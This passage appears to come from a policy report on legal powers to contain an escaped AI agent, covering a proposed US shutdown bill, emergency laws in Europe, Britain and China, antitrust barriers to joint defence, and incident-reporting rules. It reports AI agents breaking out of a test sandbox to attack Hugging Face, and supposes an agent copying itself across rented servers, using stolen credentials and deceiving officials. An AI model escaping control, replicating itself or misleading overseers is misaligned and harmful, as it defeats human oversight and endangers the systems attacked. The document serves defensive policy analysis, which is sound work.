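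The bill's biggest weakness is that it excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Under the bill, red-teaming must take place in a controlled environment, so officials could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents got out of the sandbox. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company with $20 million a day at stake would have good reason to argue that the exclusion still applied. Congress could fix this by making the exclusion end as soon as a system affects a computer outside the test.

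The fourth trigger has the reverse problem of being too broad. An agent that deleted its user's emails against instructions might be pursuing an unintended goal, but few people would want the government to withdraw the whole model over it. The proportionality requirement would help, but it leaves a lot to the Secretary's judgement.

The bill is far from becoming law. It was still in committee in late August, according to PolicyRisk's tracker, *AI Kill Switch Act*. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

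### Powers in Europe, Britain and China

The European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission ask a developer of one of the most capable models to reduce a risk if an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. Where necessary, the Commission can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine a developer that refuses. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

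The Commission must normally give the developer at least 10 working days to respond before it acts, but it can move faster in urgent cases. The developer can ask the EU's courts to cancel the decision, but must usually comply while the case is pending unless a judge suspends the measure. But the law regulates models that a company supplies to the European market. A recall would not remove a stolen copy from a server in Lyon, and a developer could argue that a model it was only testing had never reached the market.

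Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is broader. It applies to events that threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security, including those that disrupt communications, energy or health services. The government can then make emergency regulations that do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do. Under these regulations, the government could order a hosting company to switch off its machines, make a developer help, or let officials take or destroy property.

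Ministers must be satisfied that emergency regulations are urgently needed and that existing laws might be too slow or too weak. The King normally makes the regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if waiting for the King would cause serious delay. The regulations must be proportionate, and courts can strike them down. They lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though the government can make new ones.

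Ministers have never used these powers, even during the COVID-19 pandemic, so nobody knows how well they would work against an AI. The Act could apply to almost every company in the Firm A example that has machines in Britain. Its main drawback is that officials might hesitate to use such drastic powers over one suspicious server, even though switching it off could be enough to prevent an emergency.

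China's Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, covers natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and public security incidents. It does not list AI escapes separately, but the authorities could probably treat one as an accident or a public security incident. Local governments respond first, and the State Council, China's cabinet, takes over in the most serious cases. The authorities can close premises, restrict dangerous activities and requisition equipment, but they must compensate the owners of any equipment they take.

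A separate cybersecurity law lets the authorities restrict communications in a particular area with the State Council's approval. Chinese officials could therefore act quickly across many companies. Owners can challenge a measure in court, but Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party and are unlikely to stop a national emergency response while it is under way.

### What could Firm A's government do?

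Suppose Firm A is American and its escaped agent is running on rented servers in the United States, France and Britain. The US government could ask Firm A to stop the copies it runs itself and send its logs to the defenders. If Firm A refused, an export letter might stop it from serving foreign customers, but would not stop the agent on the rented servers, because Firm A is not supplying it.

The American hosting company could act sooner than the government. Its contract probably lets it suspend a customer who attacks other people, so a convincing phone call might be enough. If the company refused, officials would have no obvious power to order the shutdown on suspicion alone. They could seek a warrant to seize the server, but would need evidence of a crime. The Defense Production Act works best when the government wants to buy something, and a court might not accept that an order to suspend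 a customer was a purchase.

Even the proposed Kill Switch Act would leave this gap, because it is aimed at companies that offer powerful AI systems. It would not cover a firm that only rents out servers. It also would not cover the mid-sized firm imagined by Colgan and colleagues, which adapts another developer's model, unless that firm earned $500 million from it. An order under the bill would still help preserve Firm A's weights and records.

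In France, the Commission could tell Firm A to stop supplying the model, while French police and courts would have to deal with the server. In Britain, ministers could order the hosting company to disconnect it, but they might wait until there was a threat of serious damage. International law would determine whether the United States could act against either server from a distance.

The clearest gap is in the first hours of an escape, when officials need to isolate one server but have incomplete evidence. Several existing powers require a war, a crime or serious harm, which officials may not be able to show in time. A narrow law could let a named official order a hosting company to isolate specified machines for a few days and preserve their contents, and let the company claim compensation. The law would need to cover hosting companies as well as AI developers.

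### False alarms, abuse and the cost of waiting

The more damage an order would do, the stronger the evidence an official should have before giving it. Suppose that isolating a few servers for a day does 1 unit of harm if the alarm is false, and that waiting a day does 20 units if it is true. If *p* is the probability that the alarm is true, acting now is better when 20*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above about 5%. If the order would instead shut down a whole cloud region and do 40 units of harm, acting now is better only when *p* is above about 67%.

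Evidence that justifies isolating a few servers may not justify closing a region. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports concerns that shutdown orders could interrupt businesses that depend on the models. The Kill Switch Act partly addresses this by directing officials to first consider steps short of a shutdown, such as limiting how fast a model runs or moving customers to an earlier version.

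This calculation assumes that officials are trying to stop an AI, but they might have other motives. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that a federal judge ruled in August that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on the use of AI. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record of its reasons "slim". The ruling came six months after the dispute began, and a company with less money might not have lasted that long.

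Governments also stretch emergency laws over time. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, criticises administrations of both parties for subsidising favoured industries under an ever-wider definition of national defence. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes a $42 million payment towards a gas pipeline backed by a Republican congressman in a close election. Officials might similarly stretch an AI shutdown law with a vague trigger to punish a critic or help a firm's competitor.

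Critics of the June order have proposed several safeguards. An essay in War on the Rocks, a security publication, proposes putting the burden of proof on the government and requiring a written decision. Restrictions could continue only if independent experts confirmed the finding, and orders would lapse if the government missed its deadlines. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process based on technical facts. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set the standards.

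These safeguards need not slow the first response. An official could isolate a server immediately, but the order would expire after three days unless outside experts had seen the evidence and agreed. A judge could review it in the same period. A longer or wider shutdown would need stronger evidence and approval from more people. Britain's seven-day limit works on a similar principle, though a week is a long time for a company to have its main product offline.

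The experts would also need records that the AI could not have changed. Otherwise, the AI might trick the government into switching off a model that the defenders were using against it.

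## Does competition law stop rival developers from acting together?

Governments would need fewer emergency orders if rival developers helped one another willingly, but competitors who act together risk breaking competition law. American law already lets them share signs of an attack and lend each other staff fairly freely. It is much stricter about joint decisions to cut somebody off or halt training. A firm whose lawyers are unsure may wait hours before it helps.

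### How courts judge agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would outlaw many ordinary business contracts, so the Supreme Court limits it to unreasonable restraints. Section 1 also applies only to agreements, so OpenAI did not need to worry about it when it decided alone to lock away its own model's weights in July.

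Courts condemn some agreements outright, or "per se", including agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or limit output. The plaintiff only has to prove that competitors made the agreement, and the defendants cannot argue that it did more good than harm. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs their harm to competition against their benefits. Holland & Knight, a law firm, expects the choice between these two tests to decide the outcome of a case about slowing AI development.

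Safety can be hard to use as a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by its members before the Supreme Court, arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy, dangerous structures. The Court replied that the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide that competition itself is bad for the public. Developers would have a better argument if they could show that working together kept their services running, which directly benefits customers.

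Losing an antitrust case can be very expensive, because courts triple the damages that private plaintiffs win and can make one participant pay the full amount. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges, although they normally reserve these for clear cartels.

A small legal risk can delay help. Suppose helping Firm A would earn Firm B goodwill worth 1 unit. Firm B's lawyers see a 2% chance that a court will hold it liable for 20 units of damages, which would be tripled to 60. The expected loss is 0.02 × 60, or 1.2 units, so Firm B waits for better advice. If it risked paying only the actual damages, the expected loss would be 0.4 units and it would help immediately.

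Lawfare has published an argument that the mere perception of antitrust risk can deter cautious companies. The International Center for Law & Economics adds that most of the harm is invisible because it consists of projects that firms never start. It cites a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models but used only models they had already released. This limit could matter a lot, since most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model. But antitrust may not explain the limit, because the companies also had commercial reasons to keep unreleased models from each other.

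The Biden administration made the uncertainty worse in its last weeks by withdrawing the Justice Department and FTC's general guidelines on working with competitors without replacing them, as the free-market think tank CEI complained. In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidance should contain, according to ProMarket.

European law would also matter if an agreement affected trade between EU countries. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. An agreement can still be lawful if it improves production or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains no unnecessary restrictions and leaves real competition in the market. Firms must judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions, and the European Commission can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide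 turnover if they are wrong. In April 2020 the Commission gave drug makers a written assurance that they could work together to prevent shortages of hospital medicines. Developers would probably want a similar assurance before a joint operation in France, because an American exemption does not bind the Commission.

### Four things Firm A and Firm B might do

| Joint act | Probable treatment in a US court | What raises the risk |
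|---|---|---|
| Sharing signs of an attack | Usually lawful | Including prices, customer lists, release dates or training plans |
| Lending staff or a model | Judged by its effects, and usually lawful | Conditions on the rival's products; shutting out smaller firms |
| Cutting off a customer or supplier | Judged by its effects or condemned outright, depending on the group's power and purpose | A target that competes with the group; a cut-off that outlasts the danger |
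| Halting training | May be condemned outright as a limit on output | No end date; models that have nothing to do with the attack |

Suppose Firm A sends Firm B the stolen credentials its escaped agent has used, the addresses of its servers and descriptions of the files it leaves behind. This information would hardly help the firms raise prices. The competition risk grows if Firm A sends the agent's full logs, which could reveal what its next model can do and when it will be ready. Firm B could limit the risk by letting only its security staff read the logs. The names of attacked customers are harder to handle, because the defenders need them but competitors should not normally exchange customer lists. Firm B could contact the customers itself or give their names to CISA.

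Lending engineers or a model should also be fairly safe if it adds to the defence and leaves both firms free to compete. OpenAI offered Hugging Face model access in July without requiring it to give up any business. The risk would rise if Firm B lent its model on the condition that Firm A delay a product, or if the largest developers helped one another but refused smaller ones. Access programmes such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations a powerful model for defensive work, could raise the same concern about exclusion.

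A joint cut-off is riskier because it can count as a group boycott. In 1941 the US Supreme Court ruled against dress makers who had agreed not to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. The dress makers said they were fighting an unlawful practice, but the Court held that this did not justify a private system of punishment. Courts have since been more lenient when the group lacks market power or has a plausible business reason. A hosting company that suspends an account to stop an attack has a much better reason than the dress makers had, but it would still be safer for each company to examine the evidence and make its own decision.

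However, containment can fail if each hosting company decides separately, because a single server left running may be enough for the AI to survive. A promise by all the companies to shut down at the same time would reassure each of them that the others will act, but it is also an agreement between rivals, so competition law could apply. The companies could lawfully join in asking the government to order a shutdown. Obeying a lawful order would be much safer for them than a private agreement, but officials may lack the power to give one.

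A joint halt to training looks most like a traditional cartel, because the firms agree to make less of what they sell, but the details matter. Suppose Firm A's agent had planted malicious code in a software package that four developers use. If they stopped the affected training runs for three days to remove it, they could reasonably call this a repair. An agreement to hold back their next models for a year would be much harder to defend, even if they had good reasons to fear those models. Holland & Knight suggests that a court would view firms that agree to slow down very differently from firms that invest together in safety research but set their own development schedules.

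### Which existing protections could work within hours?

| Route | Time needed in an emergency | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 antitrust statement | None | Does not bind courts or private plaintiffs |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | None | Expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Firms can start first and file later | Reduces damages but gives no immunity |
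| Business-review letter | Days at best, often months | States only the Justice Department's intentions |
| Section 708 voluntary agreement | Hours if ready beforehand, otherwise probably months | Officials must sponsor and supervise it |

In a 2014 statement, the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of technical cyber threat information, such as the signature of a malicious program, was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the statement is a useful model for AI but does not settle whether firms may coordinate on capabilities or release dates. A judge may find the statement persuasive, but it does not prevent a customer or a state attorney general from suing.

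The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers stronger protection because it is a law. Under the Act, private companies do not violate the antitrust laws when they exchange signs of a cyber threat or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. The Act also covers "assistance" with preventing, investigating or mitigating a threat, so it could protect Firm B when it lends engineers as well as when it shares server addresses. Companies do not need approval first. The Act does not permit boycotts or protect exchanges of customer lists or future competitive plans.

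The Act applies more clearly to an AI that breaks into computers than to one that rents them. If Firm A's agent had paid for a hosting account with honestly earned money and was quietly running there, a lawyer might doubt that it was a cybersecurity threat. Defenders could reasonably answer that it was preparing an intrusion, but they might not be able to prove it yet.

The Act was still in force in early December 2026, but its latest expiry date was 11 December, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. It had already lapsed for six weeks in the autumn of 2025. Thirty-five business associations asked Congress on 1 November to extend it through 2035, as the House's version of the annual defence bill would do. The industries they represent include banks and utilities, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress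 to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

At the end of November, CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* described another temporary funding bill as apparently inevitable. The bill would help only if it extended the 2015 Act. If the Act lapsed, earlier sharing would still be protected, but firms would be unsure whether their next message was, possibly in the middle of an emergency.

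The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint research, such as a project by Firm A and Firm B to build a detector for the escaped agent. Courts must judge a qualifying project by its effects. If the firms notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement, private plaintiffs can recover only their actual damages, plus costs and interest. In the earlier example, this could cut Firm B's expected loss from 1.2 units to 0.4. Engineers could begin work the same night, and the firms could file later. But the Act generally does not cover agreements that restrict the members' other research, so it would offer little protection for a joint halt to training.

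A firm can ask the Justice Department whether it currently intends to challenge a plan, but the reply, called a business-review letter, would usually come too late. In March 2020 the department and the FTC promised to answer requests related to COVID-19 within seven days of receiving the necessary information. On 4 April the department approved a plan by medical distributors, including McKesson and Cardinal Health, to help the government find and deliver protective equipment. Even this unusually fast review would have been too slow for the attack on Hugging Face. Developers could still ask in advance about a standing plan for sharing information and lending staff.

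Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives competitors a defence against antitrust claims when they act under a government-sponsored "voluntary agreement". Officials must first find a condition that may threaten national defence or preparations for it. They then develop the agreement with companies at meetings announced at least seven days ahead. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC's chairman, must find in writing that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the agreement's purpose. To use the defence, a company must show that it acted within the agreement, and it loses the defence if it acted in order to violate antitrust law.

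The COVID-19 agreement shows how long it takes to set up this kind of cooperation. The United States declared a national emergency in March 2020. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) held a public meeting about a voluntary agreement on 21 May, and the agreement took effect on 17 August. It let companies work with FEMA on making and distributing medical supplies, supervised by the Justice Department and the FTC. The first detailed plan of action, for protective equipment, followed in December. If an AI response also started from nothing, it would probably come too late to help on the first night.

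A prepared agreement could be much faster, because developers, hosting companies and agencies could decide beforehand what evidence would trigger a joint cut-off and who would start it. Agreements can last five years, so the parties would not need to renegotiate after every incident. Section 708 also gives companies a defence against some breach-of-contract claims if an action under the agreement during an emergency was the main cause of the breach. The section stays in force even if the rest of the Act lapses, so it may be the most dependable basis for joint action that goes beyond sharing and assistance.

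### The dispute over a waiver

In September and October 2026, people argued publicly over whether AI companies needed an antitrust exemption. The debate was mostly about slowing development, and many of the objections would not apply to an emergency defence.

Dario Amodei started the dispute with an essay on 12 September that called for a deliberate slowdown. According to Lawfare, Anthropic had earlier said it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In the essay, Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and he proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety checks that a model must pass before they develop it further. A safety conversation might be only a warning, but a joint rule about when development may continue directly affects what companies sell.

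OpenAI disagreed that it needed permission. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said two days later that it did not intend to wait for an exemption. Chris Lehane, who leads OpenAI's lobbying, then said the company did not need a waiver to talk about safety with Anthropic and Google, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. His view is reasonable for ordinary security talks, but it does not show that the companies could lawfully agree on a slower schedule.

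FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson was suspicious of companies that wanted both new regulations and an exemption. He said the combination "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it could protect established firms from new competitors. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez of Cohere raised a similar objection to a waiver.

Their concern is strongest when large developers could use a joint safety rule to keep smaller ones out. It is much weaker when Firm A wants to warn others about stolen credentials, particularly if small companies get the same warning. Ferguson also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, so he is well placed to explain which kinds of emergency cooperation he would accept.

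Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was more welcoming. According to the Mondaq analysis, he thought existing law could accommodate coordination on safety, and he promised a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. He pointed to the 2014 statement. His department was also reportedly considering new guidance.

Two officials from the Biden administration also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, argued that existing laws could deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division, said that companies could make safe products without coordinating and that the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on security. Kanter is probably right about most sharing, and OpenAI's unilateral shutdown in July supports his point that companies can act responsibly on their own. But a company acting alone cannot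 stop copies of its AI running on other companies' servers.

Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests. But Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that by 7 October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The same day, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. The request went further than conversations about safety, and tying legal protection for emergency help to it could make that fairly modest protection harder to pass.

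The main weakness in the officials' reassurance is that they do not control private lawsuits. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California for allegedly agreeing to improve their products more slowly. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports rather than leaked documents. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

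The plaintiffs treat Amodei's remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision not to wait for one as evidence of intent. These are only allegations, and a court might find that the companies supported similar ideas without making an agreement. But the case gives lawyers a reason to discourage executives from asking publicly what the law allows. A private meeting with Woodward would be less risky, but no promise from him would stop another consumer from suing.

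### The Banks–Schiff proposal

On 23 July, Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Adam Schiff introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. The bill would create an antitrust exemption for work on several kinds of AI risk, including theft by certain foreign powers, help with dangerous weapons, and loss of control over critical infrastructure. It would also cover the potential for an AI to substantially reduce people's ability to monitor, contain or switch it off, which describes an escaped AI well.

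Companies could share information and assistance, including software, hardware and staff, to deal with such a risk. They could also agree to delay or limit the release, use or training of AI if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction. They would not have to wait for its approval, so they could act within hours. The department would have to keep the notice from the public.

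The exemption would apply only if companies acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk. No more than an insubstantial part of the action could serve another purpose. A company that received help would need internal controls against using it for anything else. In court, the companies would have to prove their good faith and purpose. If Firm B's executives had written that helping was a good way to win Firm A's customers, Firm B might lose the exemption for its mixed motives alone.

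The bill's protection for sharing and assistance also does not permit boycotts, but the bill does not attach that limit to agreements that restrict the use of AI. Three hosting companies that switched off an escaped AI's servers could argue that they were limiting its use, so the boycott limit did not apply. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), the sponsors' press release, gives the impression of a general ban on boycotts. Congress should make clear that companies may jointly isolate specified machines in an emergency.

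The release concentrates on Chinese espionage and shared defence, but the bill would also allow a long joint slowdown, as it sets no time limit on an agreement to delay training. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop the companies if they failed to prove good faith and exclusive purpose, or if the agreement was likely to increase the overall risk, for example by taking away models that the defenders needed. A stronger safeguard would be to let emergency restrictions expire after a couple of weeks unless officials approved an extension.

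The bill has broad support, including from Google, the Heritage Foundation (a conservative think tank) and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, argues that if companies could coordinate without legal risk, they would lose an excuse for staying silent. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) also supports the bill, and Schnabel's Law Reform Institute endorsed it in the sponsors' press release.

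The Banks–Schiff proposal went to the Senate Judiciary Committee as a separate bill, according to Policy Soup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026). Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that, earlier in the year, senators had also secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. This was apparently the same proposal or a version of it. But the Senate's defence bill stalled on 14 July, when a motion to begin debate failed by 50 votes to 46.

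Congress was still negotiating the final defence bill on 1 December, and it was unclear whether the bill would include the exemption. If Congress does not pass the exemption this term, Banks and Schiff will have to start again in a Senate with a 56–44 Democratic majority, according to Lau and colleagues. That majority could help Schiff but would not remove the disagreement over slowing development.

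## What would firms withhold, and what must they report?

An antitrust exemption would remove only one of a developer's reasons to withhold information. If Firm A's agent escaped, responders would want several kinds of it on the first day, and Firm A's lawyers could object to sharing any of them.

| What responders need | How they would use it | Why Firm A might withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's abilities and weaknesses | Predict what it will do and find ways to stop it | Trade secrets; attackers could use the same weaknesses against Firm A's products |
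| Logs of what the agent did | Recognise its work on other machines | Customers' private data; evidence for a lawsuit |
| Known copies, accounts and stolen credentials | Shut them off | The list admits to break-ins and may be wrong |
| Names of affected parties | Warn them | Confidentiality clauses; fear of claims for damages |

Trade secrets should be the easiest problem to solve. Responders need to know where the model tends to hide files, and Firm A can tell them that without revealing how it trained the model. Unpatched software flaws are harder, because a description that helps a hospital protect itself could also help other attackers. Security researchers usually tell the software's maker first, as OpenAI told JFrog in July, and wait for a fix before publishing details. During an escape, defenders might need at least a temporary way to block the attack before the fix is ready.

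### Legal reasons to wait

The US Stored Communications Act generally bars online services from disclosing the contents of customers' messages. Its emergency exception allows disclosure only to a government body, when the provider believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. If the Act covers Firm A's service, Firm A could show the FBI the conversation in which a customer started the agent, but it might be able to give Firm B only records such as account names and login times.

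Firm A would also worry about lawsuits. After a breach, companies often have outside investigators report to their lawyers, partly in the hope that legal privilege will keep the findings out of court. But in 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give plaintiffs such a report. The court thought the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit, and the bank had also given it to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. Firm A could reduce this risk by sending defenders a separate list of facts, such as server addresses, because privilege does not cover the facts themselves.

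Employees who ignored a warning may fear prosecution, but concealing an incident can be a crime in itself. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing the FTC and concealing a felony for covering up a data breach.

If Firm A is listed on a US stock exchange, it must publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, meaning important to investors. The Attorney General can allow a delay to protect national security or public safety. Firm A could still warn defenders before then, but anyone it told might leak the news or trade on it, so its lawyers may want a confidentiality agreement first.

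Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress that companies need clearer guidance on what antitrust and export-control law let them share (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Export rules could matter if Firm A wanted to send technical details to an engineer in France. He also wants agencies to explain when information that companies give them voluntarily could become public.

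The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already lets a company give a federal agency signs of an attack without losing legal privilege or trade-secret protection, and the agency does not have to release the information to the public. However, the privilege rule does not cover messages to a rival, and the Act may soon lapse.

### What agencies could not tell firms

Secrecy can also stop a government from warning companies. Suppose the NSA secretly monitors a network and learns that Firm A's agent has copied itself to a server in a fourth country. Telling the hosting company could reveal how the NSA found out, so the agency would probably classify the information. Officials can normally give classified information only to people who have a security clearance and need it for their work. Most engineers at a hosting company have no clearance, and getting one usually takes months.

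The NSA could remove the secret details and pass on only the server's address. But someone would have to approve the wording, and the hosting company might hesitate to cut off a paying customer without seeing the evidence. Executive Order 13526, the main US order on classification, lets an agency head disclose classified information to people without clearances in an emergency, when this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. An official would have to be willing to use this exception early, perhaps before anyone was sure that lives were at risk.

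Agencies can also give some company staff security clearances in advance. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre runs a scheme called Industry 100, in which employees of private companies work part-time alongside its staff while their employers pay them. A cleared engineer from a hosting company could read the NSA's evidence and judge whether it was convincing, but could not repeat it to the colleagues who run the servers. The arrangement would work best if the company had already agreed to act on that engineer's word.

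### The Frontier Model Forum's arrangement

Rival developers have one established channel of their own. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and in March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information:

- **Flaws** in models, such as jailbreaks.
- **Threats** to models, such as attempts to get unauthorised access to them.
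- **Dangerous capabilities**, including skill at cyberattacks and acting autonomously.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, among other things.

The agreement does not fit an escape very well. It defines a threat as an attempt to break into or manipulate a model, whereas an escaped AI is a model that breaks into other systems. Firm A could describe its agent's abilities under the third heading, but it is less clear where the firm would report the addresses of the agent's servers. The agreement also limits how members may use what they receive. They may, for example, improve their own monitoring or prepare response plans, but the permitted uses do not clearly include helping an outside victim during an attack.

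Three of the Forum's six members run large cloud businesses, so a warning could quickly reach the owners of a lot of computing power. But Hugging Face and Modal are not members, and neither is any Chinese developer. The Forum plans to bring in other frontier developers and explore sharing information with governments.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation given to NIST on 14 May, separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange meant to prevent future problems. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a specified kind of event. Incident response means containing an ongoing incident and repairing the damage. The Forum does information sharing and has no role in mandatory reporting. An escape would mainly require incident response,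 and a company could be good at sharing and reporting without being ready to respond.

In a longer brief published two days earlier, the Frontier Model Forum warns that firms will share less if sharing triggers a legal duty to report. It also argues that deadlines should leave enough time for thorough analysis. Both concerns are reasonable, but they come from a group whose members would have to file the reports. Lawmakers could address the concern about deadlines by requiring a few basic facts immediately and the analysis later.

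### What the law already requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first US state law to require frontier developers to report serious safety incidents. A developer normally has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the text on Counsel Stack. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

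California law did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. According to KQED, the law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. But that exclusion belongs to a separate reporting rule, for models that deceive their developers, so an escape during a test might still have to be reported if it hurt someone. OpenAI has since asked California to go beyond incident reporting, according to Fortune (2026).

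New York's RAISE Act will set a shorter deadline when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has a related law, SB 315. In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for the companies that signed it.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
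|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Loss of control or theft of weights that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority for the 24-hour notice |
| New York RAISE Act | A critical safety incident at a large frontier developer | 72 hours after determining that it occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
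| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A serious incident involving one of the most capable models | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| China's 2025 cybersecurity incident rules | A network incident in the top three of four grades | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most other operators | The sector's regulator and the police, or the provincial cyberspace office |

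China's deadlines are by far the shortest, but its rules apply to the operator of the damaged network. If an AI broke into a hospital's network, the hospital might have to report within hours, while the AI's developer might have no duty to report under the same rules.

These laws mostly keep reports within government. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says California may pass a report to its legislature, its governor, other state agencies and the federal government. That list does not include rival developers or foreign governments. According to CalMatters (2025), the public cannot obtain the reports through records requests, and the versions legislators see may leave out what a company calls trade secrets.

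The European Commission can exchange confidential information with foreign regulators if those regulators have agreed to protect it. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, but EU rules do not require developers to routinely share the lessons with competitors.

China's rules are stricter. Since 2021, they have barred people who discover a software flaw from giving unpublished details to any foreign organisation except the product's maker. A researcher in Shanghai who found the flaw an escaped AI was using could tell the American company that made the software, but not the FBI or a French hospital.

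### Bills in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would close the largest gap in California's law by making loss of control reportable even if nobody was hurt. A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. If there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. However, the bill does not define loss of control, so OpenAI could have argued in early July that it had not lost control of its agents because it could still switch them off.

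A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive the reports and share them only with personnel who had a specific need to know. State attorneys general could choose to receive copies, but the reporting rules do not mention rivals or foreign governments. Large developers would also have to give the Under Secretary the names of three contacts, which could be more useful than the report in an emergency.

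The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the bill is meant to override the incident-reporting rules in the California, New York and Illinois laws. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By 1 December, Trahan, the Democratic co-author, was rewriting the bill to expand incident reporting and let states keep stricter laws. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues.

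On 29 September, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 5601, which covers large AI suppliers to the Pentagon. The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that these suppliers would have to notify the Pentagon within 72 hours of any incident or development that posed an acute national security risk. The Pentagon would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees in Congress. These notifications would help officials oversee suppliers but would do little to help a hospital under attack.

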